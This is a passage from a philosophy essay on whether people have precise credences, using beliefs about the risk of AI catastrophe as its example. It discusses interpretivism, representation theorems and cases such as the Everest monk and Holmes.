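The method also helps with Nadia. Her preferences left her credence in catastrophe open because she minded catastrophe so much. The rescaling has no effect on propositions she is neutral about, so if she stopped minding catastrophe while her beliefs and her interest in other things stayed the same, her preferences could fix her credence in it.

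Christensen had anticipated an appeal to the preferences a person would form after acquiring desires. The monk might be unable to acquire any, or acquiring them might destroy or change his beliefs. If Zed began to care about humanity, for example, he might find a 30 percent risk unbearable and persuade himself that it was only 5 percent. Robo's observers avoid this problem by keeping "bel" fixed, but nobody knows whether a human brain has anything like separate compartments for belief and desire. If it doesn't, it may be unclear what it would mean for Zed's beliefs to stay the same while his desires changed.

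Elliott agrees that people are much messier than Robo, so he says that a person's credences depend on what their inner state does in a typical, well-functioning human being, even if it would do something else in that person.

He also accepts Christensen's point that credences have many roles, but argues that some matter more than others. In a simplified model, he gives three roles weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a state must score at least 4 to count as the credence. Suppose guiding preferences has a weight of 3, responding to evidence 2 and causing emotions 1. A state in Martin that responded to evidence and caused dread would score only 3, so it would not be a credence unless it was also connected to preferences in the right way.

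Elliott has two reasons for giving preferences so much weight. First, if a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as though there is one, we say that the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to go by behavior rather than evidence. Second, the connection with preferences explains why we can measure credences in numbers. If someone has a 30 percent credence that a gamble will have the better of two outcomes, the gamble's value to them is 30 percent of the way from the worse outcome to the better one. But nobody could say whether Martin's dread was 30 percent of what he would feel if catastrophe were certain.

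### What the same state does in other people

Lewis could give a similar reply, which, as Elliott explains, he used in his first publication for a completely paralyzed man. The man can be in pain without wincing or groaning, because he is in a state that typically makes other people wince and groan. The monk can likewise believe that he is looking at Everest, because he is in the same state that leads climbers to unpack their ropes and tourists to take photographs.

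This works well for Everest, because so many people act on beliefs about it, but less well for AI catastrophe. A few researchers have changed careers and at least one has stopped saving for retirement, but as with Helen, most of what such people do is reasonable at several different credences. In nearly everyone else, a 30 percent credence in extinction seems to lead to some conversation and perhaps a night of poor sleep. If we went only by typical effects, we might be unable to distinguish this credence from one of 1 percent, since both typically leave people's lives as they were.

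An interpretivist can widen the population, since Lewis counted possible people with similar brains as well as actual ones. We could then consider how people in Martin's state would behave if they had to choose between the risk from AI and the wheel. But we have to say what makes their state the same as Martin's. As with Karl, that is easy only if brains record confidence about extinction in the same way as confidence about rain. Otherwise, we have to identify the state by its role in beliefs about extinction, which hardly anyone acts on. The reply about Everest didn't depend on how brains record confidence, because many people act on beliefs about Everest itself.

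### The cash machine and the detective

A representation theorem shows only how we can describe a person. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can also describe a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but that doesn't make it one.

In the main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem would wrongly assign him his old credences and utilities, because it uses only his preferences.

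This is a serious objection to the view that an interpretation is correct if it fits someone's preferences perfectly. A follower of Lewis can answer that Holmes is in a state that leads other people to put their enemies in danger, so that state can count as Moriarty's state of mind. An interpretivist who considers only Holmes has to ask what else about him has changed. If he now gloats over Adler's misfortunes and reasons like a criminal, those are further facts to interpret. If nothing has changed in what he feels, thinks, says or would do, it is hard to see why we should think he has Moriarty's credences.

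Meacham and Weisberg also doubt that people maximize expected utility. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. This affects the calculation of Martin's credence, which came out at 30 percent because he would work 3 hours to lower the risk by one point and 90 hours to remove it. If the comfort of having no risk at all would make him work 50 percent longer, those 90 hours would fit a credence of 20 percent.

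### A real state without an exact number

Even if Eriksson and Hájek are right that credences are real states that behavior doesn't define, it doesn't follow that Martin has a credence of exactly 30 percent, or any other exact number. Everest is real, but there is no exact point where its slopes end and the valley begins. Similarly, Martin's state of mind might be definite even if no single percentage describes it better than the neighboring ones.

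How exact a credence could be depends partly on how finely people's confidence varies. Elliott uses the real numbers from 0 to 1 to measure credences, but notes that a few whole numbers might do instead. If human confidence came in only ten steps, there might be no difference between a credence of 28 percent and one of 32. For AI catastrophe, the number of steps near the bottom would matter a great deal, because a person with no step between "impossible" and "one in ten" couldn't have a credence of 1 percent.

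Martin might also have no credence in AI catastrophe at all. Most people have never wondered how many pianos there are in Lima. If we asked them, they would work out an answer on the spot, so it would be odd to say they already had one. Someone who says "thirty percent" the first time anybody asks about AI could likewise have had no credence before the question.

Whether Martin had a credence in AI catastrophe before we asked depends on what kind of state a credence is. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, distinguishes three views, on which credences are theoretical posits that help to explain behavior, a basic kind of mental state, or thoughts about probability. Lennertz defends a version of the third, on which a credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports something. If that is right, Martin may have had no credence in AI catastrophe until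 he thought about how likely it was.

The usual objection to this version is a case in which Amy knows that her package has arrived only if the last digit of a very large prime number is 1 or 3. The digit could also be 7 or 9, so her credence is 50 percent. But she knows that the digit follows from arithmetic she hasn't done, so she thinks her evidence supports either 0 or 100 percent. Lennertz answers that Amy can accept 50 percent as a basis for action without believing that her evidence supports it. Martin might similarly adopt 30 percent when deciding whether to sign a petition, and no figure when he doesn't need one, such as when painting the kitchen.

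Meacham and Weisberg's view is more cautious than any of these. They regard credence as a theoretical notion that grew out of everyday talk about confidence, and they think psychologists have serious work to do before we can be sure the notion is viable. Eriksson and Hájek can stipulate that their monk believes he is looking at Everest, but we can't stipulate what Martin believes. So even if the monk shows that a credence could be completely hidden, we need some other reason to think Martin is hiding one.
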